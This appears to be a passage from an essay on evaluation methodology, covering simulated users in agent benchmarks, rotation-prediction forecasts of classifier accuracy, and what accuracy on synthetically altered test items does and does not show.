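Tests of agents often replace the user with a language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent has to help a customer. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

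In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested agents with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users made the agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to nine points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an average score would hide the problem from the people it affects most.

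None of these studies tests whether language models' scores on synthetic changes predict their scores on natural ones, as Taori and colleagues did for image classifiers. A direct test would give a few dozen models the same questions in three forms: the original wording, synthetic typing errors and paraphrases, and the wording of real users. Researchers could then check whether adding the synthetic scores improves a forecast of the real-user scores made from the original scores alone. Without such a test, we can only assume that scores on synthetic paraphrases, such as those Lunardi and colleagues used, predict scores on real users' wording. The image results above also come mainly from classifiers and pixel-labelling networks, so they may not hold for vision-language models that answer questions about pictures.

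### Forecasting one model's accuracy

Transformed pictures can help with a narrower prediction, which is how well one classifier will do on new, unlabelled pictures. To do this, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, trained a network to name the object in a picture and to tell whether the picture was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The second task needs no human labels because a program turns the pictures.

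In two of their experiments they made 500 altered test sets and measured the network's accuracy at both tasks on each one. The two accuracies rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Deng and colleagues fitted a line:

object accuracy = w₁ × rotation accuracy + w₀

One study rotated new pictures and measured how often the model identified the rotation. It then forecast the model's accuracy at recognizing objects in those pictures, using a line that related rotation accuracy to object accuracy. The typical error was 2.7 percentage points for three collections of real photographs. For CIFAR-10.1, the forecast was 91.9% and the true accuracy was 88.2%.

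This method succeeds where an ordinary transformed score falls short because it takes a measurement from the new pictures. It uses the altered sets only to establish how the two tasks are related. An evaluator with only a blurred copy of the old test has no such measurement to put into the equation.

### What a drop, no drop and a high score support

A drop in accuracy on altered items is evidence that a model handles that alteration poorly, provided that the evaluator has ruled out chance, added difficulty, grading errors and contamination. If a model answers a question correctly but reliably fails it when two letters are swapped, it does not handle typing errors reliably, whatever its other scores are. The size of the drop measures only the effect of that alteration at that strength. It does not predict how far accuracy will fall on new data, since networks with very different results on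 corrupted images had similar drops on ImageNetV2.

If accuracy doesn't drop on the altered items, the model did about as well on them as on the originals. It may have done badly on both, and contamination may have raised both scores. The result also doesn't show how the model would handle other alterations or topics that the test didn't cover.

High accuracy on transformed items supports a stronger claim about a limited population. It estimates the probability that the model will give an item's correct answer after the item, drawn from the population the original test represents, is altered in one of the ways on the evaluator's list. Suppose this accuracy is 90%, and 60% of the inputs a service receives resemble the altered items. Correct answers on those inputs will make up about 54% of all inputs. The model could get anywhere from none to all of the other 40% right, so its overall accuracy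 could be anywhere from about 54% to 94%.

Altering the same test items in more ways would not narrow the range of possible overall accuracy unless the altered items resembled the inputs missing from the test set. Labelling a random sample of 400 real inputs by hand would estimate overall accuracy to within about four or five percentage points, as long as later inputs came from the same source.
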